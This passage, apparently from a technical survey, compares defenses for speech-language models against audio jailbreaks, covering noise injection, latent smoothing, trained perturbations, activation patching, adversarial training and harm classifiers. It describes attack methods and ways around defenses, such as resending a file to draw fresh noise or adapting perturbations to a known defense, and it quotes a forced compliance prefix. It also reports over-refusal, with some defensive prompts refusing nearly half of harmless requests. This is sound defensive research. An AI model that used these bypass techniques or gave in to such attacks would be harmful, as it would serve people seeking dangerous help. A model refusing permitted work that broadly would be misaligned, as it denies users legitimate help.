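| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

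With about 2,500 questions per model, changes of less than two or three points could be due to chance. GPT-4o-Audio answered only 262 questions, so its increase with crowd noise comes from about two answers.

White noise left SpeechGPT's rate almost unchanged, at 13.7 percent. This is compatible with the baseline in *SpeechGuard* if about as many answers changed from unsafe to safe as from safe to unsafe, as we would expect if the model's answers vary anyway. However, the two studies also used different questions and judges.

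The SALMONN results give defenders the clearest reason for caution. An increase of 22 points on nearly 2,500 questions is too large to be chance, and it came from the same kind of noise that the defense adds. On a second set of 2,203 harmful questions with less explicit wording, white noise raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 5 points on both SALMONN models and changed it by at most 1.3 points on any other model.

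Audio edits other than noise also weaken SALMONN's safety. Of the 20 edits Cheng and colleagues tried, 18 made SALMONN-13B less safe, including slower speech, a higher voice and greater volume. Its refusals seem to depend on the speech sounding much like the unedited synthetic voice.

The models' internal features offer a possible explanation. In the audio encoders of the three models examined, recordings clustered more by type of edit than by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio's language model, the features of edited recordings moved back toward those of the originals in later layers, while in SALMONN-7B they stayed apart. These patterns come from two-dimensional plots of features with thousands of dimensions, so they are only suggestive.

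The effect also depends on the type of noise. Crowd noise more than doubled VITA-1.5's low rate of unsafe answers, while white noise barely changed it. On MiniCPM-o-2.6, white noise lowered the rate and crowd noise slightly raised it. A model that stays safe with one type of noise may therefore react differently to another, so a defender needs to test the noise that the defense will use.

Testing louder noise makes sense only while the question remains intelligible. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), which introduced the AJailBench benchmark, checked this with human listeners. It added random disturbances to recordings over 15 rounds, took ten samples from each round, and had people rate them from 0 (completely masked) to 10 (completely clear). After 13 rounds, most samples scored below 4. The rounds don't correspond to decibels, but a similar listening test would help a defender tell whether a model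 refused a noisy question or couldn't make it out.

### Two more tests on Qwen2-Audio

Djanibekov and colleagues got no unsafe answers from loud random noise at 25/255, on either Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni.

Finding no unsafe answers in 246 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 percent. The phrase list could also have missed unsafe answers that contain no agreeing phrase. One answer in *SpeechGuard*, for example, went straight into a numbered list of ways to draw people into a gambling scheme. The choice of requests may matter too, because direct requests for bomb instructions probably get firmer refusals than *SpeechGuard*'s questions about gambling and plagiarism.

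Wang and colleagues recorded much higher rates of unsafe answers on the same model, but noise again made little difference. Plain speech got unsafe answers to 20 of 104 requests (19.23 percent), and adding unoptimized random noise raised this to 22 (21.15 percent), a difference too small to mean much. The researchers added the noise to the mel spectrogram rather than to the waveform, so this is only an approximate test of noise injection.

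The high starting rate probably comes from the typed prompt that accompanied each recording. The prompt included instructions to answer in at least five detailed steps and to begin with "Sure! Here is a step-by-step guide:". With this prompt, there should be more borderline refusals that noise could turn into unsafe answers, so the small effect of noise is more reassuring.

### When the audio is already edited

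Noise may be riskier when an attacker has already edited the recording. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-Audio by adding Gaussian noise to two kinds of edited audio. One kind had a random edit from Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method that normally tries many variations of a request until one works. The other had a random combination of edits from the toolbox of Cheng and colleagues.

| Kind of edited audio | Without added noise | With Gaussian noise | Extra successes out of 104 |
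|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N edit | 48.08% (50) | 56.73% (59) | 9 |
| Toolbox edits | 49.04% (51) | 62.50% (65) | 14 |

If the noisy and noise-free runs had used different requests, chance would produce a gap of 9 about one time in five and a gap of 14 about one time in twenty. The runs used the same requests, so the evidence could be stronger than these odds imply, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. Together, the increases in both rates suggest a real effect but don't establish one.

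Wang and colleagues think the edits leave abrupt distortions, and that the altered request becomes more effective when the noise partly masks them. But smoothing the waveform should also have reduced these distortions, and it hardly changed either rate (47.12 and 51.92 percent).

Errors by the automatic judge are another possible explanation. On 20 answers to Best-of-N audio, the judge counted 10 jailbreaks, while three people counted 7.7 on average. That gap is about 11 percentage points, more than the 9-point rise with noise. Such errors could produce the rise only if the judge made more of them on noisy audio, which is possible if noise leads to more confused answers.

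The effect, if real, involves cruder attacks than the ones noise injection is meant to stop. The defense would help people who change the speed or accent of their speech, for example. Like the reusable perturbations that survive noise, this is a reason for defenders to test more than one kind of attack.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Some systems always choose the most likely next word, so they give the same answer to the same recording every time, and a user who gets a refusal has to change something to get a different answer. Noise injection changes the recording randomly each time, so the user only has to send it again. The user can retry a plain harmful question this way, as well as a prepared attack.

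If a question has a chance $p$ of getting an unsafe answer on each draw, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this to three of the single-draw rates at 30 dB.

| Chance per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (Flan-T5, transcription first) | 2% | 6% | 25% | 44% |
| 2.5% (Mistral, safety-tuned) | 7% | 22% | 72% | 92% |
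| 7.3% (SpeechGPT) | 20% | 53% | 98% | over 99% |

At 2.5 percent per attempt, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer within about 28 attempts. The zero result on Qwen2-Audio doesn't rule out a problem, because the true rate could still be 1.2 percent, which would give a user about a 70 percent chance within 100 attempts.

The formula is correct for a single question with a known $p$, but it overstates the average over many questions if a few borderline ones account for most of the unsafe answers. Results from Feng and colleagues are useful for checking this because their models always chose the most likely next word. They made 20 versions of each request, one unedited and the others with random changes to properties such as speed, pitch and background noise. The unedited recordings succeeded 7.1 percent of the time. If every version of every request had independently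 had that chance, 77 percent of requests would have succeeded at least once, but 22.3 percent did.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with 32 edited versions per question. The attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio rose from 13.3 to 48.8 percent, whereas the formula predicts about 99 percent. The last columns of the table are therefore probably far too high as averages, but repeated attempts still made these attacks three to four times as successful.

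An attacker can also repeat a request quickly. Feng and colleagues took about 58 seconds per request to make and test 20 edited versions, including 33 seconds to edit the audio. Noise injection would save the attacker that editing time. The added risk is smaller on services that choose words at random, because their users can already get a different answer by asking again.

A limit on attempts lowers $k$ without changing $p$. If the safety-tuned Mistral service suspended an account after three refused requests, the user's chance of getting an unsafe answer would be about 7 percent according to the table, compared with 22 percent for ten attempts. Counting refusals would be better than counting all repeated requests, since ordinary users may have to repeat themselves when noise makes the model mishear them. The limit would also have to cover reworded and newly recorded versions of a question,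 and it would do little against someone who can open many accounts.

The defender could instead generate the noise from the recording and a secret key. The same file would then always get the same noise, so resending it wouldn't help an attacker if the system always chooses the most likely word. But the attacker could get different noise by changing a single audio sample.

Randomized smoothing with a majority vote over only three noisy copies would lower the chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt. If that chance is $p$ = 2.5 percent for a single draw, the chance that at least two of three answers are unsafe is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or about 0.2 percent. Ten attempts would then succeed about 2 percent of the time instead of 22, but every request would need three times as much computation. The vote would also raise the chance of an unsafe answer for any question that gets one on more than half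 of the draws.

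## Does it help to shape the noise or train the model on it?

Training a model on noise can help a lot, but the evidence for shaping the noise is mixed. White noise isn't matched to the part of the spectrum where the attack is, and it can cause errors in a model that was rarely trained on hiss. Researchers have therefore tried matching the noise to the frequencies an inaudible attack can use, and training the model on noise so that it keeps working when noise is added. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) combined the two ideas and cut jailbreak success from 76.2 to 9.1 percent, but the finished model runs without added noise, so the result is only indirect evidence about noise injection.

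### Noise where speech hides other sounds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear. The masking threshold is the level below which speech hides another sound in this way, and it changes as the speech does. To compute it, a program splits the recording into short overlapping windows, finds the strongest peaks in each window's spectrum and estimates how much each peak masks nearby frequencies. It then combines these effects with the faintest level people can hear in silence, as *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes.

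A perturbation below the threshold can still be strong. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) ran an attack of this kind on the speech recognizer Kaldi. The successful perturbations averaged only about 9 dB below the speech, measured over short segments, compared with more than 60 dB in *SpeechGuard*. White noise 30 or 48 dB below the speech would be far weaker than such an attack.

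A defender can put noise in the same places. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, made the noise at each frequency proportional to the masking threshold. In one setting, the noise has a mean of half the threshold and a standard deviation of a sixth of it, so nearly all of the noise stays below the threshold and listeners should hardly notice it. They report that the defense performs about as well as others on speech recognizers, so shaping has no clear advantage. They concede that an attacker can avoid the noise by moving the perturbation into the audible range.

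Mehlman and colleagues compared unshaped noise with noise shaped to the average spectrum of real perturbations, rather than to the masking threshold. Shaping lowered the recognizer's word error rate from 64.0 to 52.4 percent against the type of attack that the spectrum came from, but raised it from 25.8 to 65.6 percent against an attack that limited the change to each audio sample. The attacks in *SPIRIT* also limited the change to each sample, so noise fitted to one attack could easily work poorly against another.

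A defense based on the masking threshold doesn't depend on a particular attack, but it relies on the attacker wanting to stay inaudible, which someone who uploads their own harmful question doesn't need to do.

Noise that people can't hear may also harm a model. When Eisenhofer and colleagues removed everything below the masking threshold from ordinary speech, Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 percent. The recognizer had evidently been using sounds that people can't hear. Retraining on filtered speech, along with removing very low and very high frequencies, brought the rate down to 6.10 percent.

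Their defense uses this filter to remove the parts of the audio where an attacker could hide a perturbation, instead of adding noise there. An adaptive attacker still succeeded on all 50 test recordings, but with perturbations about 5 dB louder. When the researchers raised the filter's threshold by 12 dB, only two attacks succeeded, with perturbations about 24 dB louder. With a 14 dB increase, none succeeded, but the word error rate on ordinary speech reached 7.83 percent.

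### What training on noise adds

The benefit of training on noise is clearest when the noise is loud. When Olivier and Raj added noise to ordinary speech at roughly 7 to 11 dB SNR, the word error rate of the recognizer DeepSpeech2 rose from 9.7 to 63 percent. One round of fine-tuning on speech with the same level of noise reduced the error rate to 16 percent.

This training made the defense more usable, but it didn't make the recognizer harder to attack than an alternative without this training. An attacker needed a perturbation 8 dB below the speech to beat the trained version, which also used voting. The alternative, which relied on a noise filter and voting, required a louder perturbation, 5 dB below the speech, but it got 31 percent of the words wrong without any attack, compared with 14 percent for the trained version.

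A developer could also train on noise and add none at run time. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested this on four speech recognizers. They altered the training speech by changing its speed, adding echo, and mixing in recorded music, speech and background noise. A white-box attacker tried to make each recognizer transcribe audio as a chosen sentence. The training lowered the attack success rate from 88.3 to 74.0 percent on one recognizer and from 98.3 to 96.0 percent on another. On the other two it stayed at 100 percent. The recognizer with the largest drop also improved most in accuracy on noisy speech.

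Developers can instead train the model on the most harmful disturbance they can find. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rebellion* with a version of Qwen2-Audio that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each training step, they estimated which internal disturbance would most weaken the model's safe answers, and trained the model to answer safely despite it.

Huang and colleagues then attacked the trained model with AdvWave, which attaches an optimized stretch of sound to a harmful request. With three seconds of sound, the attack success rate was 26.25 percent after ordinary safety training and 1.25 percent after the new training. With about twelve seconds, the rates rose to 90 and 32.5 percent. The new training didn't change accuracy on math questions. They didn't compare their method with training on random disturbances of the same size, so the results don't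 show how much the choice of direction matters.

### Latent smoothing

Shamsaie and Modarressi returned to random noise but shaped it. They defended a 7-billion-parameter system modeled on Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. The microphone is always on, so an attack can come at any point in a conversation.

The model uses a codec, a network that compresses sound. The codec turns every 80 milliseconds of speech into 512 numbers, called a latent. It then approximates the latent with entries from eight codebooks, fixed lists of 2,048 entries each, and passes the resulting codes to the language model. The method, psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing, adds noise on both sides of the codec's encoder during training:

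1. Add Gaussian noise to the waveform, with its power at each frequency proportional to the masking threshold.
2. Encode the noisy speech and add more Gaussian noise to the latent. This noise is stronger in the directions in which ordinary speech varies most around the nearest codebook entry.
3. Convert the noisy latent into codes, so that the language model still receives valid input.
4. Compare the model's predictions for the clean and noisy codes, and penalize any difference.

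The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{clean codes}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{noisy codes})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The researchers set the weight $\beta$ to 4. A single number, $\sigma$, controls the strength of both kinds of noise.

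The model adds no noise at run time, so users hear no hiss, no extra computation is needed, and an attacker can't get different noise by sending the same file again. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them.

### The test and its results

The attackers had the model's weights and knew which defense it used. They ran 1,000 optimization steps from each of five starting points, and their perturbations had to stay at or below the masking threshold. If $|D_{f,k}|^2$ is the perturbation's power in time window $f$ and frequency band $k$, and $\theta_{f,k}$ is the threshold there, the limit is

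$$|D_{f,k}|^2 \le \eta^2\, \theta_{f,k}.$$

The attacker's budget in decibels is $20 \log_{10} \eta$. At 0 dB the perturbation can reach the threshold but not exceed it, and at −20 dB its amplitude can be at most a tenth as large.

For the jailbreak test, the researchers used 520 harmful requests and optimized a three-second opening sound for each category of request. In the hijacking test, the attacker tried to force one of 200 chosen responses during 1,000 ordinary recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both tests. The speech quality score automatically estimates how natural the model's voice sounds without an attack, and higher is better.

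| Defense | Jailbreak success | Hijack success | Speech quality | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 91.7% | 3.91 | 7.4% |
| Denoiser | 44.6% | 53.7% | 3.84 | 7.9% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 33.0% | 41.5% | 3.78 | 8.3% |
| Input smoothing | 24.4% | 28.9% | 3.62 | 9.8% |
| Adversarial training | 15.8% | 19.4% | 3.70 | 8.9% |
| Latent smoothing | 9.1% | 8.3% | 3.82 | 7.7% |

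Latent smoothing stopped more attacks than any of the alternatives, and only the denoiser did less damage to speech quality. On jailbreaks, latent smoothing beat adversarial training by nearly 7 points, a gap too large to be chance. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the results either. In a third test, which the researchers could measure without a judge, attackers tried to silence the model, and their success rate fell from 88.4 to 11.2 percent.

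Input smoothing is the closest of these defenses to noise injection, because it adds noise to the waveform at run time. It stopped about two thirds of the jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model, but had the worst speech quality and word error rate. The adaptive attacker in *SpeechGuard* succeeded much more often against noise, 68.2 percent of the time, but it could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The limit on loudness probably also helps explain why Gaussian noise in training worked better here than recorded noise did for Pizzi and colleagues.

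For the same reason, the 9.1 percent applies only to inaudible attacks. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested no budget above 0 dB, so the study doesn't show how well the defense would work against louder attacks.

Speech quality is also an incomplete measure of how much the defense degrades the model's responses. A model can sound natural while giving a wrong answer or refusing a harmless question, and unlike *SpeechGuard*, the study doesn't test whether answers are helpful.

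### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers also trained versions with one part removed or changed. They measured these on hijacking rather than jailbreaks.

| Version | Hijack success | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.3% | 3.82 |
| No noise on the waveform | 14.9% | 3.85 |
| Latent noise equally strong in all directions | 13.6% | 3.80 |
| No penalty for different predictions | 12.7% | 3.74 |
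| No conversion of the noisy latent into codes | 10.9% | 3.69 |
| Half the noise strength | 14.2% | 3.88 |
| A quarter of the noise strength | 21.5% | 3.90 |

Shamsaie and Modarressi conclude that the shaped waveform noise and the codebook-matched latent noise are the main reasons for the improvement. The table only partly supports this. Matching the latent noise to the codebook seems to help, since making it equally strong in all directions raised hijack success by about 5 points. But the waveform test removed the noise altogether, so it doesn't show whether the masking threshold is a good shape. Testing that would have required replacing the shaped noise with equally strong white noise.

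The separate effects of the individual parts also don't add up to the large advantage over training with ordinary Gaussian noise. Removing or changing the four parts one at a time raised hijack success by 2.6 to 6.6 points each. These increases sum to 18.9 points, while the gap to Gaussian training is 33.2 points. The parts may partly substitute for one another, so removing only one would understate its value. Better settings might also have made the Gaussian baseline stronger.

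The study doesn't report how often attacks succeed when the trained model also receives one draw of noise at run time, which would be the most useful comparison for someone considering noise injection. Olivier and Raj's results suggest that a model trained on noise could tolerate louder noise at run time, but their model was a speech recognizer, not a speech-language model.

### Why the certificate covers so little

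A second version of latent smoothing does add noise at run time. It runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the latent and takes the majority decision. This allows the researchers to adapt Cohen and colleagues' certificate to this version, but the deployed version has no certificate.

The number of copies limits the guarantee. Even if all 1,000 give the same decision, the researchers can be 99.9 percent confident only that the true probability of that decision is at least $0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.993$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is therefore

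$$R = 0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.993) \approx 0.616.$$

This radius applies to changes in the latent, but the attacker changes the waveform. The researchers estimate that the encoder can magnify a small waveform change by a factor of about 3.7, so the radius shrinks to about 0.17 in the waveform. That corresponds to a budget of roughly −26 dB, or a twentieth of the amplitude allowed at the masking threshold. The tested attacks had budgets from −20 to 0 dB, so the certificate covers none of them. Because the factor of 3.7 is an estimate, the −26 dB limit isn't guaranteed either.

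More copies would barely help, since even 100,000 unanimous copies give a radius of about 0.95 under the same formula, moving the limit only to about −22 dB. Covering attacks at 0 dB with 1,000 copies would require noise about twenty times as strong, and the model would probably no longer understand the speech. The researchers could certify only 47.0 percent of decisions at a radius of 0.5, so many decisions also fall short of the maximum radius.

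### Can recorded background noise protect a model?

Ordinary surroundings already weaken some attacks. Shamsaie and Modarressi simulated playing their attacks through the air, assuming the attacker had prepared for different rooms and background noise. In a medium-sized room, hijacking succeeded on the undefended model 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for a digital file. Adding babble, the sound of many people talking, at 10 dB SNR lowered the rate in the room to 29.4 percent. With latent smoothing, the same babble lowered the success rate from 4.7 to 2.9 percent.

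Real recordings also suggest that playing an attack aloud in a room makes it easier to disrupt. After a 20 percent change in the sample rate, a digital attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* still worked every time, while a version recorded with an iPhone never worked.

These results don't make babble a good defense. More than a quarter of the hijacks still succeeded, and babble at 10 dB is much louder than any noise in *SpeechGuard*. Shamsaie and Modarressi don't report how well the model answered ordinary speech with the babble present.

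No published test appears to have used recorded environmental noise as a jailbreak defense. *SpeechGuard* and *AudioJailbreak* used white noise. The closest case is *SceneGuard* (2025), which mixes suitable background sounds into recordings to make a speaker's voice harder to clone. The speech stayed 98.6 percent intelligible on an automatic measure, and the protection survived denoising and MP3 compression. This suggests that environmental noise can leave speech clear, but voice cloning is a different problem from jailbreaking.

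*FLM-Audio* (2025) and *MultiTalk* (2026) already mix recorded noise into the user's side of the conversation when they train models that listen and speak at once. This should help the models cope with noisy rooms, and it would make them convenient for a first test of environmental noise as a defense. The test would need to include harmful questions without an attack, because crowd and machine noise made both SALMONN models answer more of them. It would also need an attacker who has the noise recordings, since a fixed collection is easier to prepare for than fresh random noise.

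## How does noise compare with other defenses?

Noise does well for a simple defense, but some more elaborate methods stop more attacks, and noise does not protect against persuasive wording. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest direct comparison. On average, noise stopped more optimized attacks than four other simple defenses but fewer than the paper's own method, which adds a trained perturbation instead of a random one. Other researchers have changed the model's internal activations, trained the model on attacks or checked requests for harmful intent, but most did not test noise for comparison.

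### Noise and other simple defenses

Jin and colleagues had a speech synthesizer read 520 harmful requests and attacked four open models in six ways. Three attacks use the model's gradients to optimize sound. AdvWave adds about 2.8 seconds of optimized sound to the end of a request, a variant changes the whole recording by up to 0.03 per sample, and the third puts the same optimized sound before every request. The other three rely on wording. A second language model rewrites the request until it works, the attacker supplies examples of a model complying, or the request uses persuasion techniques.

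The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, this gives an SNR of 20 dB, which makes the noise louder than any used in *SpeechGuard*. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models.

| Attack | No defense | Noise | Trained perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized sound at the end | 53.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Optimized change to the whole recording | 68.5% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
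| Optimized sound at the start | 29.3% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 39.1% | 35.5% | 26.3% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 18.3% | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| Persuasion | 41.2% | 42.9% | 36.0% |

Noise stopped about two thirds of the optimized attacks and had no overall effect on the wording attacks. Its results varied greatly between models. With noise, the success rate of the whole-recording attack fell from 80.8 to 13.6 percent on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 79.0 to 54.6 percent on LLaMA-Omni. Most of the trained perturbation's advantage over noise comes from LLaMA-Omni. On a third model, Lyra-Base, noise did at least as well as the trained perturbation against all three optimized attacks.

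These attacks probably had more margin than those in *SpeechGuard*. Jin and colleagues stopped optimizing only when the loss fell below 0.1, rather than at the first unsafe answer. At that loss, the model should be almost certain to produce the target words. On Qwen2-Audio, noise still stopped about five in six of the whole-recording attacks. Thin margins are therefore unlikely to be the only reason noise works, although the noise here was much louder than in *SpeechGuard*.

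Two of the other simple defenses also change the audio. Local smoothing averages neighboring samples, while downsampling lowers the sampling rate from 16,000 to 14,000 samples per second and then raises it again. The remaining two change the prompt. Self-Reminder adds two reminders to be responsible, and in-context defense adds two examples of harmful requests being refused. In the next table, the attack columns show averages over three attacks on four models, and the last two columns show each defense's drawbacks on Qwen2-Audio.

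| Defense | Optimized attacks | Wording attacks | Word error rate | Chat score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 32.9% | 6.9% | 6.25 |
| Noise | 17.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% | 5.65 |
| Local smoothing | 25.3% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 5.55 |
| Downsampling | 24.6% | 32.0% | 7.9% | 5.85 |
| Self-Reminder | 26.1% | 24.4% | 33.1% | 5.64 |
| In-context defense | 23.4% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 6.16 |
| Trained perturbation | 4.8% | 24.4% | 8.7% | 5.69 |

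Noise protected against optimized attacks better than the other simple defenses, but it nearly doubled this model's word error rate. The prompts raised it even more, and Jin and colleagues suspect that the prompts made the model refuse ordinary transcription requests. On Lyra-Base, the prompts barely changed the word error rate, and noise raised it by only two points.

*SmoothGuard* (2025) describes a defense similar to noise injection that needs more computation because it runs the model on several noisy copies of each input. It then groups the answers by similarity to filter out those affected by an attack. The noise range that worked best, 0.1 to 0.2, comes from tests on images. On the audio scale used here, noise with that standard deviation would be at least as loud as the speech.

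### A trained perturbation instead of a random one

Jin and colleagues use the attacker's own technique for defense. They optimize a single perturbation that makes the model more likely to refuse attacked requests, then add it to every incoming recording. They add it to the mel spectrogram because this did less damage to ordinary requests than changing the waveform. The perturbation $\delta$ solves

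$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{refuse}}\big(f(M(x) + m \odot \delta)\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \|m \odot \delta\|_\infty \le 0.5,$$

where $x$ is an attacked recording, $M(x)$ its mel spectrogram and $f$ the model. The loss is low when the model gives a standard refusal.

The mask $m$ limits the perturbation to certain frequency bands. For each of 128 bands, the researchers measured how strongly small changes affect refusal and transcription. On most models, they kept the 48 bands with the largest effect on refusal relative to the effect on transcription. Without the mask, the word error rate on Qwen2-Audio would have been 26.9 percent instead of 8.7.

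Training used 50 of the requests and three of the six attacks. Training requires the model's gradients but leaves its weights unchanged, and the finished defense doesn't require running the model an extra time. According to the rough calculation for optimized perturbations, changes chosen to encourage refusal should add up, while random ones mostly cancel each other out.

However, the trained perturbation doesn't clearly preserve ordinary conversation better than noise does. On Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, it lowered the chat score about as much as noise did. On Qwen2.5-Omni, where the researchers used all 128 bands, it lowered the score from 7.26 to 6.02, while noise left the score unchanged.

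The trained perturbation's advantage also shrank when the attacker prepared for it. Jin and colleagues optimized AdvWave attacks on LLaMA-Omni with each defense in place. The attack success rate was 78.1 percent without any defense and stayed above 70 percent with every simple defense, including noise. The trained perturbation lowered it by 11.9 percent, to 66 or 69 percent depending on whether that figure means percentage points or a relative change. Against an unprepared attacker, the trained perturbation had kept the rate to 2.9 percent. The perturbation is the same for every request, so an attacker who knows it can add it at each optimization step without averaging over random draws.

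### Replacing internal activations

Djanibekov and colleagues propose activation patching as their main defense. They assume that an attack works through certain neurons that are especially sensitive to noise. To find these neurons, the defense compares each neuron's activation on the attacked recording with its activation on a cleaner version, which a defender would get from a denoiser. It ranks the neurons by their average difference over the sequence, then replaces the activations of the most sensitive ones with their values from the cleaner version.

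The method needs access to the model's internals but no retraining. According to Djanibekov and colleagues, it takes three times the computation of normal inference, plus the denoising. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio, applying it in either the language model or the audio encoder.

| Neurons patched | Attacks blocked | Chat score | Word error rate, clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
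| 5% of the language model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| 10% of the language model | 98.5% | 6.83 | 3.54% |
| 20% of the language model | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| 10% of the encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |

The researchers tested two versions of patching the language model, one for blocking attacks and one for chat and transcription. The first blocked about as many attacks as loud noise, but it took its replacement activations from the original recording, before the attack. A real defender doesn't have that recording, and one who did could simply run the model on it. The second used denoised audio, as a defender would, and avoided the loss in chat quality that loud noise causes. These results don't show whether the second version also blocks attacks.

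The share of attacks that the realistic version blocks is therefore unknown. It may be high, since the same denoiser alone blocked 99.2 percent. If so, the main benefit of patching over plain denoising would be a better chat score (6.80 to 6.83, compared with 6.28), but patching would use three times as much compute for inference.

Another of their methods, adding a constant to 0.1 percent of the encoder's neurons, blocked every attack, but the model then got 86 percent of the words wrong on clean speech. The blocking rate alone can therefore mislead. None of these tests included an attacker who optimized the perturbation with the defense in place.

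### Training the model on attacks

For adversarial training, Alexos and colleagues alternated between two kinds of round. In one, they attacked 6,600 spoken harmful questions, about four hours of audio, and trained the model to refuse them. In the other, they trained it to answer harmless questions helpfully, using up to 150 hours of speech. Training took a lot of compute because each attack required 30 or 50 steps, but the finished model runs at normal speed.

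The benefit was substantial. Under the strongest attack setting, the larger model answered 47 of 66 questions safely (71.2 percent), compared with 32 (48.5 percent) after ordinary safety training. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model's share of safe answers rose from 7.6 percent to at most 33.3 percent. With the smallest attack steps, the larger model's share rose from 81 to 94 percent.

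The attacker optimized each perturbation against the finished model, so these figures already reflect attacks tailored to the defense. Alexos and colleagues did not test noise. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's test on a Moshi-style model, attackers who had prepared for the defense succeeded somewhat less often against adversarial training than against noise added at run time.

The effect on usefulness is less clear. The share of relevant answers rose slightly on the larger model, from 83 to 86 percent, but this doesn't measure how helpfully the model answers harmless questions or how often it refuses them. Safety also depended heavily on the amount of harmless training data. With 25,000 harmless examples instead of 160,000, the larger model answered 18.2 percent of attacked questions safely, far fewer than after ordinary safety training. The smaller model did best with 50,000, so a developer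 would have to find the right mix for each model.

### Recognizing harmful requests

Defenses that check the meaning of a request can address attacks that rely on wording, such as stories and persuasion. Feng and colleagues tested two of these defenses on ten open models. One, VoiceShield, is a separate classifier based on Whisper that blocks harmful speech before it reaches the main model. It took about 0.14 seconds per request. The other is a system prompt with safety instructions, which requires no training or extra model run.

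| Test | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question read aloud | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak instructions | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 audio edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

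VoiceShield worked best when the harmful intent was explicit and barely helped when attackers varied the speaking style. The prompt protected against a wider range of attacks, but it also led to refusals of nearly half of the harmless requests.

Feng and colleagues did not test optimized perturbations, which can make Whisper mishear the most sensitive words. A guard based on Whisper might therefore miss some attacks that noise stops. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that a guard trained on more complex audio attacks also stopped kinds of attack not in its training data.

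Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for signs of harmful intent inside the main model. They trained simple classifiers on its internal features and found that successful jailbreaks often remained distinguishable from harmless requests in the middle layers, even though the model showed almost no tendency to refuse. Their defense uses this signal. A small network in a middle layer estimates a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, trained adapters change the features $h$ in later layers:

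$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h)).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, and $\alpha$ increases until the output meets a refusal criterion. The original weights stay fixed, but the defender needs access to the model's internals.

Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, AEGIS lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 percent. When Liao and colleagues left the tested collection out of training, the average was only 2.6 percent, although one model gave unsafe answers to 13.2 percent of one collection.

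Unnecessary refusals rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, though Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal. On Voxtral Small, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 3.2 to 10.9 percent. The risk score limits this increase. On Qwen2-Audio, applying the adapters to every request raised refusals by about 22 points, compared with 5 points when the score controlled them.

They also retested other defenses on Qwen2-Audio, but not noise. The trained perturbation of Jin and colleagues did not lower the unsafe rate on any of the three collections, and it raised refusals of harmless requests by 12 points. Its success was against optimized attacks, whereas these collections consist largely of spoken text jailbreaks, varied speech and multi-speaker dialogues. Transcribing the audio with Whisper beforehand lowered the unsafe rate from 42 to 3 percent on the dialogues but raised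 it from 17 to 31 percent on another collection.

The measured rate of unnecessary refusals depends heavily on the test questions. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) paired harmful questions with harmless ones that used similar words, such as asking how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official one. On Qwen2-Audio, one defensive prompt raised refusals of the harmful questions from 62.0 to 90.0 percent, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 21.6 to 63.6 percent. On a general audio benchmark, the same prompt raised refusals only from 1.2 to 2.6 percent.

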